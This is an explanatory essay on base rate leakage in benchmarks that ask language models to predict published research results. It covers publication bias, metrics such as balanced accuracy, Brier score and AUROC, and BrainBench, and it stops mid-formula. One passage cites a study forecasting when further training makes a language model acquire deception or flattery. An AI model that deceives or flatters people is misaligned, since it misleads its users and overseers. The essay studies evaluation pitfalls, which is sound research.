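# Base rate leakage in benchmarks that ask AI systems to predict research results

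## Why most published results are positive

An outcome-prediction benchmark asks a language model to predict the results of experiments that researchers have already run. The model reads what each experiment was meant to test, and how, and the benchmark's builders compare its prediction with the actual result. Researchers have built several of these benchmarks since 2024. A high score can look like evidence that AI systems can judge research ideas, or even do research, but most of the benchmarks take their questions from published papers, and most published papers report positive results.

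*An Excess of Positive Results* by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compares 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 that journals had accepted before anyone knew the results. Suppose a researcher shows a model the plan of each study and asks whether the results supported the hypothesis. A model that always answers yes, without reading any of the plans, would be right 96% of the time on the ordinary papers and 44% of the time on the others.

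A set's base rate is the share of its experiments that worked, and a constant forecaster is a model that gives the same answer to every question. Base rate leakage is the credit a forecaster earns because the selection of questions made one answer common, rather than because the forecaster can tell which experiments worked.

Forecasts of research results are meant to distinguish ideas that will work from ideas that won't. Experiments cost money, and a laboratory usually has more ideas than it can test, so a good forecaster could help it decide which to run. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe leading AI laboratories as already using language models to design experiments and set research priorities. Forecasts could also serve as a training signal or a filter for AI research agents, which propose and test ideas with little human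 help. In such a loop, as Chauhan (2026) points out in *Dead Science Walking*, the automated evaluator determines which hypotheses survive into the next round. A forecaster that predicts success for all twenty of a laboratory's candidate experiments doesn't help the laboratory choose among them, and an agent that earns the same reward for every idea can't learn which ideas are good.

### Counting the positive results

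Few published results are null, meaning that the expected effect or improvement did not appear. For example, a political scientist would have a null result if readers found a claim about equally convincing whether or not they knew that someone had made it in formal testimony.

Fanelli (2010), in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, measured how common positive results are in 20 disciplines. Fanelli searched 10,837 journals for papers containing variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis", took a random sample where a discipline yielded more than 150, and checked whether each paper's authors concluded that the evidence supported their first hypothesis. Of 2,434 papers, 2,045 (84%) were positive. The share ranged from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry, with computer science towards the lower end.

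The method is rough, and its errors run in both directions. Fanelli counted partial support as positive, which raises the figure. But researchers who test several hypotheses sometimes start with one that they later reject in favour of another, so a few of the papers coded as negative actually reported a positive finding. Fanelli also knew each paper's field while coding it, which makes the gaps between fields less trustworthy than the overall level. Even if those gaps are only approximate, they affect how a score should be read, because an accuracy of 85% would beat the constant forecaster by about 15 points on the space science papers and lose to it on the psychology papers.

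*A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* summarizes a later count by Fanelli of 4,656 papers, in which the share supporting the main hypothesis rose from 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007.

Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used a language model to extract information from 101,475 articles published in 156 political science journals between 2010 and 2024, after checking its work against that of trained graduate students. About 39,820 of the articles used statistics. Of their abstracts, 94% contained at least one statistically significant result, one that chance alone would rarely produce, and 1.7% contained only null results.

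However, about 18% of the abstracts mentioned at least one null result, nearly always alongside a significant finding. The base rate of a benchmark therefore depends partly on how its builders turn a paper into questions. If they ask only about the headline finding, almost every answer is yes, but asking about every finding includes some null results.

Briggs and colleagues also worked out how many nulls there ought to be. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect that really exists, and they took 25% as the average for their discipline. They assumed, generously, that three quarters of the hypotheses political scientists test are true. For the false ones they allowed the conventional 5% chance of a false alarm. The expected share of nulls among all tests is then

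1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.80.

A study that runs five independent tests, each with an 80% chance of a null result, would get five nulls with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Because only a handful of published abstracts report nothing but nulls, the chance that such a study is published with any null in its abstract must be around 4%. This estimate depends on the assumed power and the number of tests, but filtering remained heavy when both were varied.

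### Following a known set of experiments

Finding out which results go unpublished requires a list of experiments drawn up before the results came in, because a count of published papers leaves out the rest. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) used such a list from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), an American programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of adults for researchers chosen by competition. Reviewers vet every proposal and the programme requires adequate statistical power, so a null result from TESS is hard to blame on a sloppy or tiny study.

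Franco and colleagues searched for papers from the experiments that TESS ran between 2002 and 2012, and wrote to the researchers whose papers they could not find. They determined the results and publication status of 221 experiments. They classed a result as strong if most or all of the hypotheses were supported, null if most or all were unsupported, and mixed otherwise.

| Result | Never written up | Written but unpublished | Published | Total |
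|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4 | 31 | 56 | 91 |
| Mixed | 10 | 32 | 40 | 82 |
| Null | 31 | 7 | 10 | 48 |
| All | 45 | 70 | 106 | 221 |

Researchers published 62% of their strong results and 21% of their null results, a gap of about 40 percentage points. They wrote up 96% of their strong results and 35% of their null results, a wider gap of about 60 points.

These counts show base rate leakage directly. Nulls made up 22% of the experiments that researchers ran and 9% of those they published. A forecaster that always predicted a non-null result would be right 78% of the time on all the experiments and 91% of the time on the published ones. The improvement comes entirely from the selection rule, which determines which experiments become questions. TESS probably understates the problem. Franco and colleagues argue that researchers who have worked to win a TESS place have more reason than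 most to publish whatever they find.

The bias against publishing null results has since weakened, at least among TESS projects. Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Knowledge Production Processes*, surveyed researchers who applied to TESS between late 2012 and early 2018. Among the 107 funded projects in their sample, researchers had published 75% of those with a significant main result and 46% of the rest, which is still a large gap. The share of null results that nobody wrote up had fallen from 65% to 28%.

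### Where the null results go

Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be written up and published more often than null results. In these survey experiments, most of the loss of null results happens before any editor sees a manuscript. Moniz and colleagues found that among papers that TESS researchers submitted, journals published 82% of those with significant results and 81% of those without.

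Franco and colleagues classified 26 detailed replies from researchers who had found a null result and never written it up. Fifteen had given up because they thought a null had no chance of publication, though some of them found it interesting. Nine had moved on to other projects. The fifteen had some reason for pessimism. In *The Null Result Penalty* (2022), Chopra, Haaland and colleagues showed economists descriptions of studies that differed only in the result, and the economists rated the null versions as less publishable, lower in quality and less important. Researchers may well be anticipating a penalty that no longer shows in the papers that do get written.

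Results also go unreported within published papers. The political science experiments that Franco and colleagues compared with their original questionnaires had measured 8.7 outcomes on average, but the articles reported 5.5. If authors tend to keep the outcomes that worked, a paper can be positive even though much of the experiment was not. Researchers sometimes also test a failed hypothesis again on a different sample. Two of the 26 researchers whose TESS experiments failed later published support for the same hypotheses using smaller samples of people who were easier to recruit. A published positive result therefore doesn't guarantee a real effect. For *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had significant results, compared with 36% of the repeats.

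Some of the skew, however, arises without bias, because researchers prefer to test hypotheses they have reason to believe. Fanelli notes that a formal test often comes after personal observations, preliminary results and intuition. If the power in the formula above is raised to 90% and three quarters of the hypotheses are still true, 69% of tests come out significant, even when no results are left unpublished or selectively reported.

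Benchmark builders face the same problem whether positive results are common because researchers choose their experiments well or because failed experiments go unpublished. The constant forecaster, which always predicts a positive result, scores 69% either way. The model then gets credit for selection done by the researchers or by the publication system.

### Plans on record before the results

Scientists have two main ways to reduce publication bias, and they affect base rates very differently. In preregistration, researchers publicly record a dated plan for a study before they know the results. Readers can then see unannounced changes to the plan, but researchers can still drop the paper afterwards, and journals can still reject it. In a Registered Report, reviewers judge the plan and the journal commits to publishing the paper before the results exist, so it can't reject the paper for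 a null result.

Among the 1,098 preregistered articles that Briggs and colleagues found, 6.3% of abstracts contained only null results, more than three times the share for all statistical articles, but 93% still contained a significant result. In psychology, Scheel and colleagues found support for the first hypothesis in only 44% of Registered Reports, compared with 96% of standard reports. Publication bias may not explain the whole gap, since researchers choose the format and those who doubt a hypothesis have more reason to choose a Registered Report. Scheel and colleagues call reduced bias a plausible factor and leave room for others.

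In one large sample of economics trials, most of the publicly available results were null. Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Publication Bias*, listed every hypothesis preregistered in the American Economic Association's registry of randomised trials, more than 5,000 from 318 studies. Eight or nine years after registration, only 42% had a publicly available result, and 64% of those results were null. When the team pressed researchers for missing results, those they received had the same mix of nulls as the ones already public, which gives no sign that researchers had held back nulls more often than significant results.

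Much of the conflict with political science probably arises because Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues counted hypotheses, while Briggs and colleagues counted abstracts. The registered trials averaged about 16 hypotheses each, and a paper can contain ten nulls and still open its abstract with a significant finding. On the economists' list, a model that always answers no would be right 64% of the time, compared with 36% for one that always answers yes.

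### Papers about new methods

Many outcome-prediction benchmarks concern machine learning, where there is less evidence about how often published results are positive. Bao and colleagues observe that computing researchers seldom frame a paper as the test of a hypothesis, so a search like Fanelli's misses most of their papers. The typical paper introduces a new method and compares it with baselines, the existing methods it is meant to improve on. Questions drawn from such papers tend to be about whether the new method beat the baselines, and researchers rarely write a paper about a method that didn't.

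*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that applied machine learning to the equations of fluid flow. In 93% of the articles, researchers claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a weak baseline, a version of the traditional method that a competent user would have improved on. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that negative results were absent because researchers almost never publish them, not because machine learning almost always wins.

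Weak baselines, unlike unpublished null results, affect the outcome of the experiment itself. The new method really does win, because the researchers compared it with a method it could beat. A model asked to predict the outcome can therefore correctly answer yes without knowing anything about fluids. It is unclear how far the 93% figure applies to machine learning in general, because solving fluid equations is a small specialism in which the older methods are unusually strong.

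### Why newer papers do not help

Benchmark builders have worked harder on a different fault, contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains the actual answer. A model trained on a paper can recall its result instead of predicting it. Bao and colleagues left the preprint archive arXiv out of their study because its full text is routinely included in training data. The usual remedy is to use only papers that came out after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing, and ideally to check that no earlier draft was in circulation.

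Political science data show that testing a model only on articles published after its training data ends can prevent contamination without changing the base rate. Suppose the training data stops at the end of 2019. The model may have read any of the articles from 2015 to 2019, but it can't have seen the results of the 16,768 statistical articles from 2020 to 2024 unless drafts leaked. Yet Briggs and colleagues found a significant result in 94% of abstracts in the earlier period and 95% in the later one, while abstracts reporting only null results went from 1.6% to 1.7%. A forecaster that always predicts a significant result would therefore do about as well on the later articles as on the earlier ones.

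A model's habit of expecting positive results can also carry over to papers published after its training cutoff. Bao and colleagues asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses for the research puzzles behind recent preprints. In 0.8% of papers, the human authors had hypothesized that an expected effect would be absent, and every model did so less often. No model proposed such a hypothesis in 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had. The researchers suggest that models learn this from a literature with few null results, although they did not establish the cause. If they are right, a model can learn from old papers to expect experiments to work, and it will usually be correct about new ones.

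## How a forecaster can score well by guessing that the experiment worked

The share of published results that are positive depends on how often experiments work, and on how much more often researchers publish the ones that do. Let p be the share of all experiments that work, s₁ the probability that a positive result reaches print, and s₀ the probability that a null result does. The positive share in print is then

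p·s₁ / (p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀).

The numerator is the share of experiments that become positive papers, and the denominator is the share that become papers of either kind.

Suppose that laboratories run 1,000 experiments, that 30% of them work, and that researchers publish 80% of the positive results and 10% of the nulls. The 300 experiments that work produce 240 papers and the 700 that fail produce 70, so 77% of the 310 papers are positive. A forecaster that always predicts that the experiment worked is right for 77% of the papers but only 30% of the experiments.

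Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, used an expression of the same form to model how repeated tests turn a claim into an accepted fact. They noted that only the ratio of the two publication probabilities matters. The odds that a published result is positive are the odds among all experiments multiplied by s₁/s₀. Here that is 3 to 7 multiplied by 8, which gives 24 to 7, or 77% positive. If researchers published 8% of positive results and 1% of nulls, the literature would be a tenth of the size but still 77% positive. If p stays at 30%, a ratio of 3, about what Franco and colleagues found for survey experiments, makes the literature 56% positive, and a ratio of 20 makes it 90% positive.

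A ratio of 8 is realistic for some fields. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive. They published three of the 24 negative trials as negative and another five as if they were positive. The other 12 trials were in neither group. If we exclude them, a forecaster that always predicts success would be right for 61% of the remaining 62 trials. Researchers published 45 of those 62, and the forecaster would match the paper's claim for 93% of the published trials.

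Nobody can calculate p, the share of experiments that work, from the published papers alone. 77% of published results could be positive because 30% of experiments work and positive results are eight times as likely to be published as negative ones, or because 77% of experiments work and both kinds of result are equally likely to be published.

### Accuracy can rank forecasters backwards

A model with a little skill, which we can call the lenient model, might answer yes for 90% of the experiments that work and 70% of those that don't. It would produce these rates if it could reliably predict the result of one experiment in five and guessed on the rest, answering yes seven times out of eight. On the papers, it is right about 216 of the 240 positive results and 21 of the 70 nulls, for an accuracy of 76%, one point below the constant forecaster. On all 1,000 experiments, it is right 480 times,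 or 48%.

A strict model answers yes for 70% of the experiments that work and 30% of those that don't, so it is better at telling the two apart. Its accuracy is 70% both on the papers and on all the experiments. A benchmark built from the papers would therefore rank the forecasters in reverse order of ability, with the constant forecaster first, the lenient model second and the strict model last.

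The lenient model beats both constant forecasters only when the base rate is between about 44% and 75%. To beat "always yes", the nulls it catches (30% of all nulls) must outnumber the successes it misses (10% of all successes), which requires a base rate below 75%. To beat "always no", the successes it catches must outnumber its false alarms, which requires a base rate above 44%. The base rate is above this range for the papers in the example and below it for the full set of experiments, so the model's skill doesn't show in either.

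Meteorologists met this problem in 1884, as Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair*. John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published results for 2,803 tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. G. K. Gilbert then pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%.

A recent commercial case is closer to research forecasting. In an A/B test, a company shows some visitors its existing web page and others a changed version, then compares how many of each go on to buy. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) tested whether a language model could pick the winner from screenshots. In the library that supplied the tests, the changed page had won 257 of 337, or 76%, partly because people who compile such libraries prefer to feature wins. At companies with mature testing programmes, only 10–20% of changes win. On 33 tests where the model's repeated votes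 were unanimous, it was right 25 times, also 76%. Always picking the changed page would have been right 31 times. The model picked the original page six times and was wrong each time, and it picked the changed page in both tests that the original won.

### Measures that allow for the base rate

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on null cases. The constant forecaster gets every positive case right and every null case wrong, so it scores 50%. The lenient model scores 60%, the average of 90% and 30%, and the strict model scores 70%. These scores are the same for the papers as for all the experiments. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) uses constructed examples to show that if a model's accuracy on each kind of case stays fixed, changing the mix of cases alters its overall accuracy but not its balanced accuracy.

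In response to Finley, the logician C. S. Peirce proposed a measure equivalent to balanced accuracy. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of tornadoes correctly forecast. Finley scores 0.523, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 76%, so he had some skill even though his accuracy was lower than that of a forecaster with no skill. Dooskin's model had a balanced accuracy of 40% on its 33 unanimous calls.

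The other common measures need probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Suppose the constant forecaster gives every experiment a 77% chance of success, while the lenient model gives 82% where it answered yes and 53% where it answered no. Those two figures are the shares of published experiments in each group that worked.

| Measure | Constant forecaster, 310 papers | Constant forecaster, 1,000 experiments | Lenient model, 310 papers | Lenient model, 1,000 experiments |
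|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 30% | 76% | 48% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Brier score | 0.175 | 0.435 | 0.165 | 0.401 |
| Skill score | 0% | −107% | 6% | −91% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a null), so lower is better. A forecaster that says 50% every time scores 0.25. One that always states the correct base rate b has an expected score of b(1 − b), as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. That is 0.175 on the 310 papers and 0.04 on a set that is 96% positive. A low Brier score may therefore show only that most of the outcomes were the same.

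For the same reason, skill on lopsided questions improves an average Brier score only slightly. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set in which half the questions have a base rate of 50% and half have a base rate of 5%. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but only states the base rate on the other questions scores about 0.125. A forecaster that knows only the base rate of the rare events but has modest skill on the 50% questions scores about 0.1, which is better.

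A skill score deals with this by comparing a forecaster with a reference. It is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's error to the reference's error, so 0% means no better than the reference and 100% means perfect. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide from an Australian weather research centre, lists random chance and the long-run climate among the usual references. The reference in the table is a constant forecast equal to the base rate of the set in question. Against it, the lenient model has a skill score of 6% on the papers. Against a constant forecast of 50%, the same model would score 34%, but a forecaster that always predicted 77% would score 30%.

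In real results, too, a model's measured skill depends on the forecast it is compared with. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) compares the error of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the errors of two simple forecasts. The model's squared error was 47% lower than that of a forecast that every treatment would have no effect, and 39% lower than that of a forecast equal to the average effect in the other papers.

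AUROC is the chance that a forecaster ranks a random positive case above a random null case, with ties counting as half. The lenient model ranks the positive case higher in 27% of pairs and ties in 66%, which gives 0.60. Like balanced accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on how many positives and nulls the set contains. But it depends only on the order of the probabilities, so the lenient model would still score 0.60 if it gave 99% and 98% in place of 82% and 53%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes the same criticism of AUROC in medicine, where a doctor has to act on the probability itself and not just on the ranking.

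Balanced accuracy also doesn't measure how useful an answer is to someone acting on it. The lenient model's balanced accuracy is 60% both in the papers and across all 1,000 experiments, but when it answers yes, the experiment worked 82% of the time in the papers and 36% of the time across all 1,000.

Calibration, another popular measure, can be perfect without any skill. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it gives a 77% chance happen 77% of the time, so the constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated on the papers. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a forecaster that gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, but one that gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, is far more useful despite its worse calibration.

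Some measures that seem to correct for the base rate do so only partly. Dooskin relies on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Every constant forecaster gets a kappa of zero, but the lenient model gets 0.23 on the papers and 0.14 on all the experiments. The F1 score combines the share of yes answers that are right with the share of positive results that the forecaster predicted, and does not count correctly predicted nulls. On the papers, the constant forecaster gets an F1 score of 0.87 and the lenient model gets 0.86.

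F1 can also mislead when the base rate shifts between training and testing. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a diabetes dataset in which the disease was more common in the test population than in the training population. A new method appeared to raise F1 by 0.089, but the gain disappeared when the older method's probability threshold for predicting "yes" was also adjusted.

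### How the skew gets in without a yes/no question

Some benchmarks ask which of two methods performed better, and shuffle the order so that each position is correct half the time. A forecaster that always picks the method listed first then scores 50%. But if the paper introduced one of the two methods, a model can choose the one with the newer or more elaborate description. If the paper's own method wins 90% of published comparisons, a model that always recognises it and picks it scores 90% without judging either method. Its balanced accuracy is also 90%, because the two answers are equally common. Choosing the changed web page in Dooskin's library is the same strategy.

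Benchmark builders can test for particular shortcuts. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) checked whether a forecaster favoured newer or longer ideas, and whether adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea would lead the forecaster to pick it. The forecaster slightly preferred longer ideas, but novelty and laboratory names had little effect. Such tests cover only the shortcuts their designers thought of. A more direct check is to score a forecaster that always picks the paper's own method.

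Questions about the direction of an effect have a similar weakness. Researchers usually predict a direction, and published studies rarely report significant results in the opposite one, so a model that can work out what the researchers hoped for will usually be right. For real treatments, guessing that the outcome improved can also work without knowing what the researchers hoped for. When Vivalt coded economic outcomes so that a positive number always meant an improvement, few of the effects were negative.

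Selection also raises the average published effect. Suppose the successful experiments have an average effect of 0.4 standard deviations and the nulls average zero. The average effect is then 0.12 across all 1,000 experiments but 0.31 across the 310 papers. A model that has learned to predict about 0.3 will have small errors on the papers but will overestimate the average effect of untested ideas by a factor of more than two.

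Combining questions from several fields can make a model appear skilled even on measures that a constant forecaster can't exploit. For example, a benchmark might combine 100 questions from a field where 90% of the answers are yes with 100 from a field where 30% are. A model that uses only these two rates gives every question in a field the same probability, so its AUROC within each field is 0.50. On the combined set, its AUROC and balanced accuracy are both 0.81, and its skill score against the overall base rate is 38%.

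Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, showed this with an imaginary planet that has two islands and completely unpredictable weather. Each island's forecasts of whether the temperature would exceed zero were random draws from its own climate. As Hamill and Juras made one island warmer and the other colder, the skill score and the AUROC of the combined forecasts both rose, although neither island's weather could be predicted. They propose calculating the score separately for each group and then averaging.

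In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues tried to predict which bad behaviours, such as deception or flattery, a language model would pick up from further training on a given dataset. A forecast based only on how often each behaviour usually emerges had an AUROC of 0.713 over all the questions. Within a single behaviour its AUROC was exactly 0.500, because it assigns the same probability to every dataset. Pooling the behaviours also reversed one relationship in their data. Across all behaviours, a model that misbehaved more before the training seemed more likely to get worse, but for any one behaviour it was slightly less likely to.

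Correlations between predicted and actual effect sizes have the same problem. If effects average 0.1 in one group of studies and 0.5 in an equally large group, and vary within each group with a standard deviation of 0.2, then predicting each study's group average gives an overall correlation of 0.71. The correlation within each group is undefined because the predictions are identical.

A model trained on past papers learns the selection rule along with whatever else the papers contain. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on past comparisons between research ideas match or beat much larger general-purpose ones. Some of this gain may come from a better understanding of research, and some may come from familiarity with which kinds of idea win published comparisons. If the test questions come from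 the same source as the training questions, both raise accuracy.

Chen and colleagues wanted to train a forecaster on written reasoning, so they had a model produce forecasts with explanations and kept only the explanations that led to a good enough forecast. Because the model tended to predict that bad behaviour would not emerge, they kept an explanation for 87% of the cases where it didn't emerge and 34% of the cases where it did. Originally, 26% of cases were positive, meaning bad behaviour emerged. The selection formula gives a training set that is 12% positive, matching the share they report. They expect a model trained on such a set to predict too few positives, however good its reasoning.

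General training on scientific text could have the opposite effect, if Bao and colleagues are right about what models learn from it. Lee has proposed a direct test of whether language models overestimate how often experiments succeed. Lee would give models the starting information for 200–500 completed clinical trials, ask for each trial's probability of success, and look at the probabilities for the trials that failed. Lee reported no results from this test.

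### Why a 50/50 question set is only a partial cure

A benchmark builder can remove the most obvious advantage of always guessing "positive" by including equal numbers of null and positive results. In the example, the builder would keep all 70 null papers and a random 70 of the 240 positive ones. The constant forecaster's accuracy then drops to 50%, and the lenient model scores 60%, the same as its balanced accuracy. A builder who knew the publication ratio could go further by instead keeping every paper and counting each null one eight times. This would return the positive share to 30% and the lenient model's accuracy to 48%, as in the full set of experiments.

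Both corrections assume that the 70 published nulls resemble the 630 unpublished ones, but researchers and editors don't choose which nulls to publish at random. Nissen and colleagues point out that a null result is surprising, and so easier to publish, when most people believe the claim it contradicts. In one version of their model, the chance of publishing a null rises linearly with the community's belief in the claim. If that chance is 10% when nobody believes the claim and 100% when everybody does, a null has a 91% chance of publication when belief is 90% and a 19% chance when belief is 10%. They also cite a case in evolutionary ecology, where the first papers on a link between bodily symmetry and mating success all reported strong associations, and null results appeared in growing numbers only after the idea was established.

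The published nulls may therefore be mostly large, careful tests of well-known claims, while the unpublished ones include many small studies of little-known ideas. This could distort a balanced score in either direction. A model that relies on how plausible a hypothesis sounds would do badly on the published nulls, because those hypotheses sounded plausible, while a model that detects signs of a large replication could do well. Suppose the second model correctly predicts 60% of the published nulls, 27% of the unpublished nulls and 90% of the successes. It would score 75% on the balanced set, but its balanced accuracy on all the experiments would be 60%.

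When a benchmark builder writes extra questions with the opposite answer, the wording can reveal which answer is correct. Paleka and colleagues examined forecasting questions that other researchers had generated from news articles. News mostly covers things that happened, so the builders added altered questions whose answer was no. Many questions were still too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes/no questions in one such set. A builder who turns published findings into false ones could easily leave similar clues.

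Having few nulls also makes scores noisy. With 240 positive papers and 70 nulls, the lenient model's balanced accuracy of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. If the 310 papers were 94% positive, as in the political science literature that Briggs and colleagues studied, only about 20 would be nulls and the margin would be about 10 points. The benchmark could then barely distinguish the lenient model from a constant forecaster. Balancing the whole set also doesn't balance each field, so a model that guesses based on how often each field reports positive results can still score well above 50%.

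### When using the base rate is right

It is reasonable for a forecaster to use base rates. A weather forecaster who ignored the climate would do worse, and so would a doctor who ignored how common a disease is. Bayes' rule starts from the base rate, expressed as odds of success, and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how much more often a given piece of evidence appears when experiments work than when they don't. For a yes from the lenient model, it is 90% divided by 70%, or about 1.3. Starting from a base rate of 77%, that gives the 82% in the table.

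If the goal is to predict what a forthcoming paper will report, 77% is the correct starting point, and a model that starts from 50% is worse at the task. The best forecaster that Chen and colleagues built uses the base rate of each bad behaviour as one of its four inputs. When they removed it, the AUROC fell from 0.797 to 0.655. Differences between categories can also be useful. A funder choosing between two fields would want to know that ideas in one of them usually fail.

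The score is misleading when applied to a setting with a different base rate. A laboratory choosing among untested ideas draws from the 1,000 experiments, not the 310 papers. If it trusts the constant forecaster's 77%, it will expect 770 successes and get 300. The forecaster's Brier score rises from 0.175 on the papers to 0.435 on the experiments, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 50%.

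If the laboratory knows the publication ratio, it can correct the probabilities by dividing the odds by 8. The lenient model's 82% becomes 36% and its 53% becomes 12.5%, which are the right figures for the full set of experiments. A laboratory with records of its past experiments can use its own success rate instead. A laboratory with neither can't work out the correction from the published papers.

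The funder has a harder problem, because fields differ in how selectively they publish as well as in how often their experiments work. Imagine two fields in which 30% of experiments succeed. In one, researchers publish positive results eight times as readily as nulls, and in the other twice as readily. Positive results will make up 77% of the first field's literature and 46% of the second's. A funder relying on a model that has learned those rates would send the money to the first field, although its experiments are no more likely to work.

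A model that scores low on published papers can still help a laboratory choose which experiments to run. When the lenient model answers no about a published experiment, it is wrong in 24 of 45 cases. But across all 1,000 experiments, it answers no 240 times and is right about 210 times. A laboratory that dropped those 240 ideas would run almost a quarter fewer experiments and lose a tenth of its successes.

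## Questions taken from published papers: BrainBench and SciPredict

In BrainBench, a forecaster has to tell a real neuroscience abstract from a copy with a different result. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built the benchmark from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote 200 of the altered copies, and the language model GPT-4 wrote 100. Each copy has the same background and methods as the original, with only the smallest edits needed to change the main finding, such as swapping the roles of two brain regions or replacing "decreases" with "increases". Every mention of the finding was changed so that the text stayed coherent.

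For comparison, the researchers recruited 202 neuroscientists and used the answers of 171. They left out people who failed attention checks, never rated their confidence or expertise, or admitted to cheating. The 171 had about ten years' experience on average, and each judged nine pairs.

The 15 language models did not have to answer a question. Luo and colleagues gave each model the two versions separately and took the one with the lower perplexity as its choice. Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a model. As the model reads, it assigns a probability to each token, a word or part of a word, given the tokens before it. For a text of t tokens,

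perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

The models averaged 81.4% on the 200 pairs that neuroscientists wrote, compared with 63.4% for the experts and 50% for guessing. Experts whose self-rated expertise was in the top fifth for a given abstract scored 66.2%. Every model beat the experts' average, and results were similar on the pairs that GPT-4 wrote. The models included Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

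### Had the models seen the abstracts before?

Luo and colleagues checked for contamination by comparing each abstract's perplexity with how far an ordinary file-compression program could shrink it. If a text is hard to compress but a model predicts it easily, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, the check is weak for scientific papers. For some models, the researchers knew exactly which articles were in the training data, and those articles gave similar results to articles that were not. In a separate comparison, the models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early abstracts were more likely to have circulated as preprints before training ended.

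A model that could not have seen the answers gives stronger evidence. Luo, Sun and Love (2024), in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, trained versions of GPT-2, a small and outdated model, using only neuroscience publications from 2002 to 2022. With a token vocabulary also built from neuroscience text, a version with 124 million parameters scored 63%, which matched the experts but was 18 points below the 2023 models. A version with 774 million parameters beat the experts, so a model can outscore neuroscientists on BrainBench without having read any of the abstracts.

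Ruling out contamination still leaves base rate leakage untouched.

### Choosing the version that sounds like a finding

The paired format gives no advantage to a forecaster that always gives the same answer, but it also removes the question of whether the experiment worked. Reversing a direction or swapping two brain regions usually turns one positive finding into another, and the instructions warned GPT-4 against altering non-significant findings. A forecaster therefore almost never has to predict that an expected effect will be absent, and a high score is no evidence that it can make such predictions.

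A model can still gain from the selection of papers by working out what the researchers hoped to find. Suppose that 90% of published abstracts report an effect in the direction that the researchers predicted. A forecaster that can identify the prediction from the background of 70% of the abstracts, and guesses on the rest, would score

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%.

It would score close to the models' average without being able to tell a correct prediction from a mistaken one. Measuring this would require labeling each abstract with the result its authors expected, and the benchmark's pairs don't have these labels.

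Luo and colleagues did test a simpler shortcut, in which models prefer the real version only because its wording is more natural. Models using this shortcut should do nearly as well when they see just the sentence containing the result. They did much worse, and the researchers concluded that the models were combining information from across the abstract, including the background and methods. Accuracy also fell when the researchers mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield, so general neuroscience context was not enough to maintain it.

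These tests are evidence against the idea that the model just prefers natural-sounding sentences, but a forecaster that guesses what the researchers hoped to find would fail them too. It needs the background to learn what they hoped. The single-sentence test also kept the model from combining evidence across sentences. Many abstracts contained several altered sentences, which a model can consider together when it reads the full abstract. The single-sentence test presented them separately, and the researchers averaged the model's accuracy over them. If a model were right 65% of the time on one sentence, and three sentences gave independent evidence, a majority vote would be right 72% of the time. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore have nothing to do with methods.

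Comparing perplexities also uses text that comes after the result. Call the text before the altered words c, the real and altered words r and r′, and the text after them d. If the two versions are equally long, the model picks the real one when

[log p(r | c) − log p(r′ | c)] + [log p(d | c, r) − log p(d | c, r′)] > 0.

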